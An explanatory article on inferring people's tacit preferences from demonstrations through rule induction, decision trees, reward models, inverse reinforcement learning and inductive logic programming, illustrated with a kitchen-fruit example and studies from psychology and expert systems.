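# Learning Tacit Human Preferences from Demonstrations by Inducing Rules

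## Tacit preferences, demonstrations and rules

People often choose consistently without being able to say what guides them. A person or machine choosing on their behalf can try to learn the pattern from examples by recording their choices, finding explicit rules that account for them, and applying those rules to new cases. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on versions of this procedure since the 1960s. Much of the early work dealt with the judgement of specialists such as physicians, and some recent work deals with household robots that must suit the people they serve.

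A woman puts fruit away in her kitchen while a helper watches. On Monday she washes some apples and puts them in a bowl on the table, and she puts the oranges in the fridge unwashed. On Thursday she washes some pears and adds them to the bowl, then cuts up a melon and puts the pieces in the fridge. A week later she asks the helper to put away the shopping, a bag of plums and bananas. She doesn't say whether to wash or cut the fruit, or where to put it. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) for simulated household robots from requests like hers. Its 290 preferences concern single actions (such as how full to fill a container), where things belong, or the order of jobs. In each problem, the robot has three recordings of earlier behaviour and an instruction that omits the preference it needs.

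Each recording of the woman at work is a demonstration, a recorded example of a person acting or choosing, with no explanation. She is the demonstrator. A preference is a regularity in what she favours when she has more than one option. It is tacit if she has not stated it and perhaps could not. A rule is an explicit statement of which option she favours under which conditions, in plain words or a formal language. Rule induction is the search for general rules that account for a set of examples.

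A helper who had watched her might induce the rule that she washes fruit she eats with its skin on and puts it in the bowl, and puts all other fruit in the fridge. This skin rule fits everything she did on both days. So does a citrus rule, under which citrus and cut fruit go in the fridge and everything else goes in the bowl after a wash. The two rules agree about the plums but disagree about the bananas, which go in the fridge under the skin rule and in the bowl under the citrus rule. When several rules fit the same examples equally well, this is called underdetermination, and a few choices provably fit a great many rules.

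### The limits of asking

Asking her would probably work for the bananas, and asking people often does work. But some people can't answer, and others give a wrong answer without realizing it.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can recognize a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. The economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox in a 2014 paper on employment. The paradox matters for automation because a programmer ordinarily has to describe a task in full before a machine can do it.

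Unlike Polanyi's face-recognizer, who knows she can't explain how she recognizes a face, people tend to explain their own preferences fluently. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that such explanations can be misleading. In their best-known study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. When asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part. In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which was meant to prompt the answer "Tide" when they were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorizing doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to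 20%. Students who answered "Tide" explained that it was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain a choice, they often judge which causes would plausibly lead to it, without consulting any memory of how they decided. Their explanation is correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They added that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

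The stockings study is still in dispute. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that the study gives no reason to distrust introspection, because sceptics ask people to introspect on the causes of a decision when they should ask about the act of deciding. This hardly matters for the helper in the kitchen, who can use anything that predicts the woman's next choice, including causes she cannot introspect on.

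Newer experiments pose a more serious challenge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option was described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much weight they had put on each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding such participants lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants knew less about how they had combined the attributes, as their reports of using mental shortcuts corresponded only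 weakly to the estimated use.

The two sets of findings can be reconciled. Morris and colleagues' participants had the nine attributes in front of them, whereas no shopper would have listed "position on the table" among the things that make a good stocking. So asking people seems to work well for learning how much a familiar feature counts, but badly when they haven't noticed the feature. Morris and colleagues also give reason to worry about learning preferences by watching. They showed each participant's choices to another person, who was offered a bonus for accuracy, and these observers named the participant's weights less accurately than the participant had.

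### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Engineers ran into the same trouble in the 1970s, when they began to build expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge, typically as if-then rules, and can give reasons for their advice. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) described how his group at Stanford got the rules for PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests. The engineers worked through 100 selected cases with a lung physiologist and extracted 55 rules, none of which appeared in any medical textbook. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the physiologist about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly agreement was defined. Feigenbaum thought that experts keep such knowledge private because they are unable to share it, not because they are unwilling, and that it emerges when someone patiently works through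 many specific problems with them.

Building PUFF took less than 50 hours of the expert's time, but it was a small system. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, estimated that interviews usually produced a few rules per person per day, while a complex task might need hundreds or thousands. Feigenbaum called this the bottleneck problem, and it became known in the field as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, thought that more interviewing would not solve it. Tests in his Edinburgh laboratory had convinced him that the more complex a skill is, the smaller the share of it that experts can put into words.

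Michie's workaround started from how experts train apprentices. They state few rules and mostly present a graded series of examples, from which the apprentice works out the rest. A program that could do the apprentice's part would need only the expert's decisions. Quinlan defined the task precisely. The program is given a set of cases, each described by the same list of attributes and labelled with a known class, such as "bowl" or "fridge". It has to find a rule that correctly classifies both these cases and new ones.

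If two cases match on every attribute but belong to different classes, no rule written in those attributes can classify both correctly. Suppose the woman puts hard pears in the bowl and ripe ones in the fridge, but the helper's notes record only the kind of fruit. No rule based on those notes can reproduce what she does with pears. Michie's laboratory got its vocabulary, the features and concepts available for writing rules, by asking experts. Those who could not articulate whole rules could still easily name the measurements that mattered, though they commonly included some that turned out to be superfluous. This agrees with what Morris and colleagues found forty years later about people and their weights. Learning from examples therefore still involved some asking.

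Large language models, which can write rules in ordinary prose, have revived the idea. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk et al., 2026) found that guidance drawn from expert tutors' behaviour worked better than guidance the experts had stated themselves.

### Imitation and numerical scores

A machine can also learn from demonstrations without any rules. The most direct way is imitation, where a program learns to map situations directly to actions. Trained on recordings of the kitchen, it would do with the plums what the woman did in the most similar situations. Nobody has to choose a vocabulary in advance, so the program can in principle pick up habits that no words describe. But it has to work out which parts of the recording matter. The light, the camera angle and the position of the fridge determine most of what each frame shows, and her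 preference shows only in a few movements.

Xu and colleagues compared having a model plan its actions directly from the recordings with having it first write down the preference it had inferred and then plan from that sentence. They measured error by edit distance, the number of steps one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, the average error fell from 16.6 to 8.4 when it wrote the preference down first, and to 5.2 when the researchers supplied the true preference. EILEV, a specialized model for learning from first-person video, gained nothing (23.0 both ways), so the benefit depends on the model being able to use the sentence. Most of the direct planners were general models with only three recordings, so an imitator with months of footage from one kitchen might do much better.

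The other alternative is to fit a numerical score. The program assigns each option a number, higher for options the person likes more, and adjusts the numbers until they account for the recorded choices. Researchers call the result a reward model or a preference model. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If s(a) and s(b) are the scores of two options, the probability that the person chooses a over b is

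P(a over b) = exp(s(a)) / (exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b))))

If the bowl has a score of 2 for apples and the fridge has a score of 1, the probability that she chooses the bowl is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If she used the bowl three times out of four, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If she used it every time, the best-fitting difference is infinite, so the program needs a penalty to keep the scores finite.

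In practice the program computes the score from features of the option, or with a neural network, so that it can also score fruit she has never bought. Scores handle wavering and trade-offs better than a flat rule does, because they give odds rather than a single verdict. But the formula compares the option she took with one she turned down, and a demonstration may not show what she turned down. A recording of a woman filling a bowl does not show whether she ever considered the fridge. A short list of weights on named features, like the ones that Morris and colleagues estimated, is nearly as easy to read as a rule, but the woman could not check anything in a neural network with millions of parameters.

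### Gains and losses of writing rules down

The main argument for rules is that people can check them. The woman can read the skin rule, object that bananas go black in the fridge, and correct the rule. Michie described a cycle in which the program displayed its rules and the expert judged whether they made sense. If some did not, she edited them or, more often, supplied new examples to correct them. If an imitator mishandles the bananas, the woman can only supply more examples. Rules are also easier to reuse. "Fruit with an edible skin goes in the bowl" means the same in a kitchen with different cupboards, and Xu and colleagues report that preferences expressed in words generalized better than direct imitation to scenes that looked unfamiliar.

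Writing a preference down as a rule can also distort it. The rule omits anything its vocabulary can't express, as well as matters of degree. If the woman keeps pears in the bowl three times out of four, a rule that puts pears in the bowl is wrong a quarter of the time, and a reader can't tell this from the rule. Readable rules carry another risk. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, people explain their own behavior by judging which causes are plausible, so they will probably judge a proposed rule by its plausibility too. The woman might approve the skin rule because it sounds like a sensible reason for washing fruit, when she actually decides by how much room is left in the bowl. Her approval is some evidence for the rule, but a better test is fidelity, meaning how well the rule predicts choices of hers that weren't used to find it.

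Using examples from her kitchen to put away a new bag of shopping therefore takes several steps, any of which can fail even if the others succeed. First, somebody has to collect the examples. If she never brought a banana home while the helper was watching, the record holds no direct evidence about bananas. A person or a program then proposes candidate rules in some vocabulary. Several will fit, so the next step is to select among them, perhaps by preferring the simplest or by asking her about a case where they differ. The selected rules then have to be applied, which can be difficult when one points to the bowl and another to the fridge. The last step is transfer, which means using the rules on tasks, settings or people other than those they came from, such as unpacking vegetables or putting fruit away for her husband, who may like his apples cold.

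## Why a few choices fit many rules

The skin rule and the citrus rule both fit everything the woman did with her fruit, and many other rules would fit too. We can count the possible rules in a smaller problem. Suppose the helper goes to work for the woman's neighbour, who puts some fruit in the fridge and leaves the rest out. Each time, the helper notes five yes/no features: whether the fruit is cut, whether it is washed, whether it is ripe, whether it is a weekday, and whether the neighbour is in his own kitchen. A rule lists the conditions under which fruit goes in the fridge. It can require a feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so five features allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 rules. Under one rule, only ripe, unwashed fruit goes in the fridge. Under another, which ignores all five features, all fruit goes in the fridge.

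On Tuesday, at home, the man washes some ripe strawberries, cuts them up and puts them in the fridge. A rule that fits can require any feature the strawberries had, or ignore it, but can't require its absence. That leaves two possibilities for each of the five features, or 32 rules. On Saturday he cuts up a ripe melon without washing it and puts it in the fridge. This rules out any rule that requires washing or a weekday, which leaves 8. On Sunday he puts some ripe peaches in the fridge whole and unwashed, so cutting isn't a requirement either, and 4 rules are left.

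| What the man did | Cut | Washed | Weekday | Ripe | Own kitchen | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in the fridge | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 32 |
| Put melon in the fridge | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 8 |
| Put peaches in the fridge | no | no | no | yes | yes | 4 |
| Left pears on the counter | no | no | yes | no | yes | 2 |

After the peaches, four rules remain for what goes in the fridge: all fruit, ripe fruit, any fruit in the man's own kitchen, and ripe fruit in his own kitchen. They give the same result for ripe fruit at home, which is all the helper has seen, but differ on unripe fruit and on fruit in other kitchens. On Monday the man leaves some hard, unripe pears on the counter. This is the first time he has kept anything out of the fridge, and it eliminates the two rules that ignore ripeness.

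The helper still doesn't know whether the man would put ripe fruit in the fridge at his sister's house. More examples from his own kitchen wouldn't help, because a rule that requires his own kitchen and a rule that ignores it would fit all of them equally well. If something never varies in the examples, they can't show whether it is one of the person's reasons. This also applies to things the helper didn't write down, such as the season or whether someone was watching.

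Features that vary only together cause a similar problem. If the man had left the unripe pears out at his sister's house, the helper would have eliminated only the rule that puts all fruit in the fridge, because either the pears or the house could have been the reason. Real choices are usually like this, since the options differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. People assume she chose it for its small classes rather than its earlier place in the alphabet. But a standard Bradley–Terry model treats every recorded difference as an equally plausible cause, and in the paper's experiments each option was described by 4,096 numbers. Limiting the model to a few named dimensions improved its predictions.

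The helper got from 243 rules to 2 only because the list was so restricted. Five yes/no features make 32 possible combinations. If a rule may treat each combination separately, there are 2³² rules, or about 4.3 billion. The man's four choices settle four of the combinations, leaving 2²⁸ rules, or about 268 million. For any combination the helper hasn't seen, exactly half of these rules put the fruit in the fridge, so without some restriction on the form of the rules, the helper can't learn anything about new cases from the examples. A restriction can also exclude the correct rule. If the man refrigerates fruit that is ripe or cut, his rule was never among the 243, and the helper will wrongly leave a hard, cut-up pear out of the fridge.

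### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman described this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called an object "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two statements imply different colors for emeralds first observed after that date. Similarly, the man's record fits a rule that puts ripe fruit in the fridge until New Year and on the counter from then on.

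Goodman argued that we can't dismiss such rules just because they mention a date, since whether a rule needs to mention one depends on the language. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if observed before the date, otherwise green) would need to mention the date to explain what "green" means. He thought people generalize with words that have worked well for them in the past. If he was right, part of what makes a rule reasonable is the history of its vocabulary, which the helper can't learn from the fruit.

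In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) to apply the problem to the person who follows the rule. If a woman has only ever added numbers below 57, her sums fit both addition and a function Kripke called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke argued that no fact about her past behaviour, or even about her mind, settles which she meant. Even if Kripke is wrong, the helper faces a difficulty, because the man may never have thought about fruit in other people's kitchens, and then he has no rule about it for the helper to discover.

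### Many rewards for one behaviour

A few choices can also fit many sets of numerical scores. For tasks with several steps, researchers use a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and assume that people try to collect as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain what a person does.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given behaviour optimal and found that there are many. The simplest gives zero reward for everything, which makes every possible behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives as sharply as possible. This gives a usable answer, but the choice is a convention, because the other reward functions also fit the behaviour.

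Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked how much stays open even with unlimited data. Suppose first that the man always does what is best for him. His behaviour then shows which actions are best in the situations he reaches, but not by how much. Formally, a new reward function R′ has the same best actions as the true one if there is some function Ψ, which assigns a value to every situation, such that

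E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every situation s and action a, with equality exactly when a is one of the truly best actions. Here s′ is the situation that follows, E is the average over what may follow, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Many choices of R′ and Ψ satisfy this. In situations that the man never reaches, the rewards are almost entirely free. His sister's kitchen could be worth nearly anything to him, as long as it isn't so attractive that he should have gone there.

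The helper could learn more if the man sometimes made mistakes. If the worse a mistake is for him, the less often he makes it, then the helper can infer how much he cares from how often he makes mistakes. Skalse and colleagues proved that two kinds of ambiguity remain even then, not counting situations he can't reach.

One of them, potential shaping, moves reward between the steps of a task. It takes any function Φ of the situation (with a value of zero once the task is over) and replaces R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose the man earns 1 for putting a washed peach in the fridge, which ends the task, and 0 for anything else, with γ = 0.9. Washing a peach and then putting it away is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Now let Φ be 5 when there is a washed peach on the counter and 0 otherwise. Washing the peach earns 4.5 and putting it away earns −4, so the total is still 4.5 + 0.9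 × (−4) = 0.9. He would behave the same way under both reward functions, but anyone who read the new one as a list of his preferences would conclude that he likes washing peaches and dislikes putting them away.

The other ambiguity arises when actions have uncertain results. Suppose the man tosses peaches at a bowl and half of them land on the floor. A reward of 1 for the bowl and 0 for the floor averages 0.5 per toss, and so does a reward of 0 for the bowl and 1 for the floor, so his behaviour can't show which is right. If someone gives him a bigger bowl that catches nine peaches in ten, the averages become 0.9 and 0.1, and the two reward functions now lead to different choices. Skalse and colleagues proved that where the chances differ between the old setting and the new one, the learned reward can be practically anything. Their result requires that the reward can depend on an action's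 outcome as well as on the action itself.

The ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decisions, it doesn't matter which one a program picks. A helper that never leaves this kitchen doesn't need to know about others. Watching the man in more varied settings can also reduce the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can resolve it if the person's choices are noisy in a particular, known way.

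### Mistakes and preferences

All of these results assume that the man acts to get what he wants, either perfectly or with a known kind of noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They described behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a course of action, and it contains all of the person's skills, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the result, p(R). They even supposed that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

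Very different explanations still fit. The man may want ripe fruit cold and act sensibly to get it. He may want it warm but perversely always do whatever serves his wishes worst. Or he may put ripe fruit in the fridge automatically, without wanting anything. The perverse explanation can fit anyone's behavior. If −p treats every reward function as the planner p would treat its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. The automatic planner ignores the reward function, so it is compatible with every reward function.

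Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Turning the sensible explanation into the perverse one adds only two minus signs to the program. The automatic explanation may well be shorter than the sensible one. Any explanation that fits must reproduce the man's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone, and the automatic explanation is hardly more than that program with a reward of zero attached. A realistic explanation also has to specify which of his actions are mistakes and how bad they are, which takes a lot of detail. In one study they cite, irrelevant numbers (the last digits of people's social security numbers) changed how much people would pay for goods. A realistic planner would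 have to reproduce the size of this effect, which seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The argument about minus signs is a proof, provided the programming language can express such simple operations briefly. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but they would need to know that explanation first. The claim that realistic explanations are longer than the automatic one is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, and that the same person's judgement can shift with the order of the questions.

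Nobody seriously believes the man is perverse, but the same difficulty can arise between two ordinary motives. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and he can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. He has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him with a big win, and thinks his confidence means he probably will win. Calling is sensible either way, even though the two motives are exact opposites in this hand. A friend could usually tell which motive she had by watching her on other evenings, but would be relying on many assumptions about what people want and how they think.

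### Assuming or learning how people err

Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They conclude that people must share many of them, since people often agree about each other's motives, and that a machine needs some too. In practice the programmer supplies them. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most algorithms assume that people either behave optimally, are Boltzmann-rational, or maximize causal entropy, which roughly means earning reward while staying as unpredictable as possible. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action a is proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the total reward a person can expect after taking it and β is a positive number that is higher for more reliable people. Better actions are therefore always more probable, which rules out the perverse and automatic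 explanations.

People's mistakes aren't random. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month ahead, and still misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long a job will take, so she probably wanted to finish earlier. But an algorithm that models her errors as random can't distinguish this from the opposite case, in which she overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later. Modeling the wrong bias could be worse. For example, an algorithm that assumes she overvalues immediate pleasures might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night.

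With the right theory of a person's bias, we can learn more from their choices than from a rational person's. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one is. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to head for the larger reward.

Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tried to learn them from data. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around a grid with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, some gave in to nearby temptations, and half also made random errors. They trained a neural network to infer how each demonstrator planned and what its rewards were. They then planned a route using the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum possible reward that route earned.

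Assuming that demonstrators were optimal earned 67% on average, and assuming that they were Boltzmann-rational earned 80%. Results for the optimal assumption ranged from 87% when it was true to under 9% when the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational. Learning the biases earned 89% when the network first saw thousands of tasks with known rewards, and 86% when it had no known rewards but started out imitating an optimal planner. With neither the known rewards nor that starting point, it earned 2.6%.

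These were simulated demonstrators on small grids, and Shah and colleagues also found their network was a poor substitute for an exact planner. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact model earned 98%, compared with 87% for the network that had seen known rewards. Still, the experiment suggests that crude assumptions can help a lot. Assuming that people are roughly competent was enough to avoid the absurd explanations, even though most of the simulated demonstrators weren't optimal. The same assumption may not be enough to answer finer questions about real people, such as whether someone is being careful or timid.

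### When prediction is enough

A helper could also work without separating the man's wants from his mistakes. If it only has to do what he would do, it only needs to predict his actions, and all of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations predict the same actions. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an early version of this approach. Its algorithm may never find the expert's true reward function, but it performs almost as well as the expert when measured by that function. Similarly, the rule "ripe fruit goes in the fridge" can be accurate whether the man likes cold fruit or just stores it there out of habit.

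This is a good answer as long as the man's behaviour is worth copying. Suppose he puts his ripe peaches at the back of the fridge, forgets them, and throws half of them away every Friday. A helper that predicts him perfectly will do the same. To do better, it has to decide that he didn't mean to waste them, but he might like a full fridge and not mind the waste. An assistant trained on the choices of the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study would likewise favour the right-most pair of stockings, even when a better pair lay on the left.

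More accurate prediction doesn't solve this. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the version without help was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do on new grids with the walls moved, even though its inferred rewards were nearly worthless. It was right 62% to 73% of the time, depending on the demonstrator, compared with 56% to 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. Its reward score was 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, so it had probably captured their behaviour in the planner and learned almost nothing about what they wanted.

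Testing rules on the man's future choices therefore can't show whether a rule describes his preference or his mistake. The helper has to assume something, for example that people don't buy peaches in order to throw them away. It could also look for other evidence, such as whether he swears when he finds the rotten ones, but it would then be assuming that people swear about things they didn't want.

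## Inducing rules in a formal language

A helper meant only to predict the neighbour's choices still has to find a rule that fits them. With five yes/no features, it could check all 243 rules one at a time. With 41 features there would be about 36 billion billion, so a program needs a way to search without listing every rule. It also needs a formal language, a notation in which each expression has a fixed meaning, so that it can test a candidate rule against the record automatically. The language determines whether rules can describe the attributes of a single case, relations between things, grades that run from worse to better, or the order of events.

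### Attribute rules and decision trees

Quinlan's program ID3 takes a table of cases, like the one for the neighbour's fruit, and builds a decision tree. This is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a decision. ID3 starts with the question that most reduces uncertainty about the decision, divides the cases by their answers, and repeats the process on any group that still contains different decisions. If a share p of the cases went in the fridge, the uncertainty is

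H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 if all the cases agree and 1 if they are evenly split. The neighbour put three of his four lots of fruit in the fridge, so H is 0.81. Asking whether the fruit is ripe removes all of this uncertainty. Asking whether it is cut, or whether it is a weekday, removes 0.31, and asking whether it is washed removes 0.12. Asking whether he is in his own kitchen removes nothing, because he always was. ID3 therefore asks about ripeness and stops.

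Two rules remained after the earlier count, and ID3 selected the one that does not depend on the kitchen. No evidence favored that rule over the other, but it means ripe peaches will go in the refrigerator at the sister's house too.

Suppose that on Wednesday the man cuts up a hard, unwashed pear at home and puts the pieces in the fridge. None of the 243 rules now fits. The AQ programs, which Ryszard Michalski began developing in the late 1960s, can handle this because they build a rule out of several alternatives. AQ picks one refrigerated case, such as the cut-up pear, and searches for the most general conditions that cover it without covering any fruit he left out of the fridge. This pear differs from the pears on the counter only in being cut, so the first alternative is "cut", which also covers the strawberries and the melon. AQ sets those cases aside and turns to the peaches, for which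 "ripe" and "at the weekend" both work. If the designer has set the program to favour conditions that cover more of the refrigerated fruit, it chooses "ripe". The resulting rule, "cut or ripe", is in disjunctive normal form, meaning that it is a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions that must all hold.

*Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980) used an AQ program for the best-known comparison between induced rules and experts' stated rules, in this case for diagnosing soybean disease. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) described the resulting system. The researchers chose 41 descriptors that a grower could check without a microscope, such as the month, the rainfall, and whether leaf spots had yellow halos. Plant pathologists then explained how they diagnosed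 each of 17 diseases, and the researchers wrote these explanations as formal rules. Separately, the program induced its own rules from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. One of its rules diagnosed purple seed stain if the leaves were normal and the seeds were abnormal but of normal size.

Real plants often meet only some of a rule's conditions, so the system scored how well each rule matched. It offered the best-matching disease as its first diagnosis and listed close runners-up as alternatives. The researchers tested both sets of rules on 340 cases.

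| | Rules stated by experts | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis offered | 2.1% | 0% |
| Diagnoses offered per case, on average | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The experts' rules nearly always included the right disease but often did not rank it first. Perhaps the pathologists could name the relevant symptoms but not say exactly how they combined them. That would match what Morris and colleagues found about people choosing homes.

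The gap of 26 points calls for caution. The induced rules may have scored high partly because the data were easy. *Large Soybean Database* (1988), the description that Ming Tan and Jeff Schlimmer supplied with a public version of the data, reports that a quite different learning method reached 97.1% after training on 290 cases, and it cites another paper on why the diseases are so predictable. The experts' low score is harder to confirm. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) passes on a note by Marion Edwards, who had tried to apply the experts' rules to the public data by hand and could not reproduce the published results. The public data differed from the original and contained contradictions, including 144 plants that had a normal stem but had fallen over. But one of the rules also looked wrong, because it required below-normal rainfall for a root disease, while all ten public cases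 of that disease had above-normal rainfall, as did ten of the 17 in a file from Michalski's group. If the rule was written down wrongly, and not just misprinted, the error made the experts look worse than they were.

Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, raised a different objection. The soybean program had used background knowledge from experts, so the study compared examples plus expert knowledge with expert rules alone. They ran an experiment without such help. Students graded 100 imaginary lecturers, each described by four attributes such as teaching method and attitude towards students, and then wrote rules to match their own grades. Of the 39 who did the grading, only 14 finished rules they were satisfied with. For each of these 14 students, the researchers trained several programs on 70% of the student's grades and tested them on the rest.

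The students' rules had an average squared error of 1.27 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.32 for a neural network, 0.53 for linear regression, and 0.55 for the Ordinal Learning Model, a symbolic program that works from stored examples. So models learned from examples did better than stated rules here too, although the students weren't experts and couldn't revise their rules repeatedly, as the builders of a real expert system would. The regression did about as well as the symbolic program, which suggests that the advantage came from using examples rather than from any particular way of representing them.

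Programs like ID3 and AQ have trouble with slips in the demonstrations. If the man once leaves ripe peaches on the counter because the phone rang, a program that must fit every case will add an exception for them. Later versions drop conditions or alternatives that few cases support, which removes some rare but genuine preferences along with the slips.

### Rules about relations and comparisons

A preference for keeping bananas away from apples concerns two fruits and their locations, so it is hard to express in a table with one row per fruit. Inductive logic programming handles such preferences by writing rules with variables that can stand for any object. The program receives examples, background knowledge (such as the layout of the kitchen), and a description of the forms a rule may take. It then searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, account for the examples.

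Mark Law, Alessandra Russo and Krysia Broda at Imperial College London developed one such program, ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs). An answer set program describes a problem in logical rules, and its answer sets are the solutions that the rules allow, such as the acceptable ways to put away a bag of shopping. In *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (2015), they extended ILASP to learn a person's preferences from pairs of solutions in which one is better than the other. ILASP expresses these preferences as weak constraints, which penalize a feature of a solution without forbidding it. Each weak constraint has a weight and a priority level. The better solution has the lower total penalty at the highest level, and lower levels matter only if there is a tie.

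Suppose the helper has recorded two choices by the woman who washes her apples. She preferred two whole fruits in the fridge to one piece of cut fruit on the table. When no cut fruit was on the table, she preferred having no whole fruit in the fridge to having one. A penalty for whole fruit in the fridge, used alone, gets the first choice wrong, and a penalty for cut fruit on the table, used alone, leaves the second tied. If both penalties are 1 at the same level, the first choice still comes out wrong, because the arrangement she preferred gets a total of 2 and the other gets 1. Raising the penalty for cut fruit on the table to 3 gets both choices right, and so does moving it to a higher level.

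ILASP looks for the shortest set of constraints that gets every pair right, but these two sets contain the same conditions, so it can't choose between them by length. They differ on whether four whole fruits in the fridge are worse than one piece of cut fruit on the table. The helper would need to see the woman make a choice like that to tell whether she was weighing the two problems against each other or always putting one first.

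If the woman contradicts herself, no set of constraints fits every pair. Later versions of ILASP therefore add a penalty for each example the rules don't fit, and minimize the length of the rules plus the penalties. The search also takes a lot of computation, because each additional type of condition the designer permits multiplies the number of possible rules, and ILASP has to search combinations of those rules.

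Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, used inductive logic programming to derive ethical principles from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. Each case in their system GenEth (2014) presents two possible actions. An ethicist chooses the right one and grades how far each action satisfies or violates duties such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy. The program subtracts one action's grades from the other's. A principle consists of one or more sets of minimums for these differences, and an action counts as preferable if the differences meet any one set. The search starts with minimums so low that every action counts as preferable to every other. It raises them until no action that the ethicist rejected counts as preferable, and it adds another set if this has excluded some of the right actions.

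An earlier program by the Andersons and Chris Armen produced a principle for health workers whose patients refuse treatment. The worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and would lead to either any harm or a severe loss of benefit. To test GenEth, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about situations in which its principles applied, and the ethicists agreed with its answers about 88% of the time. But the principle for health workers only combines grades that someone still has to assign, and it is often harder to judge how autonomous a patient is or how severe the loss would be than to apply the principle.

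### Contradictory decisions

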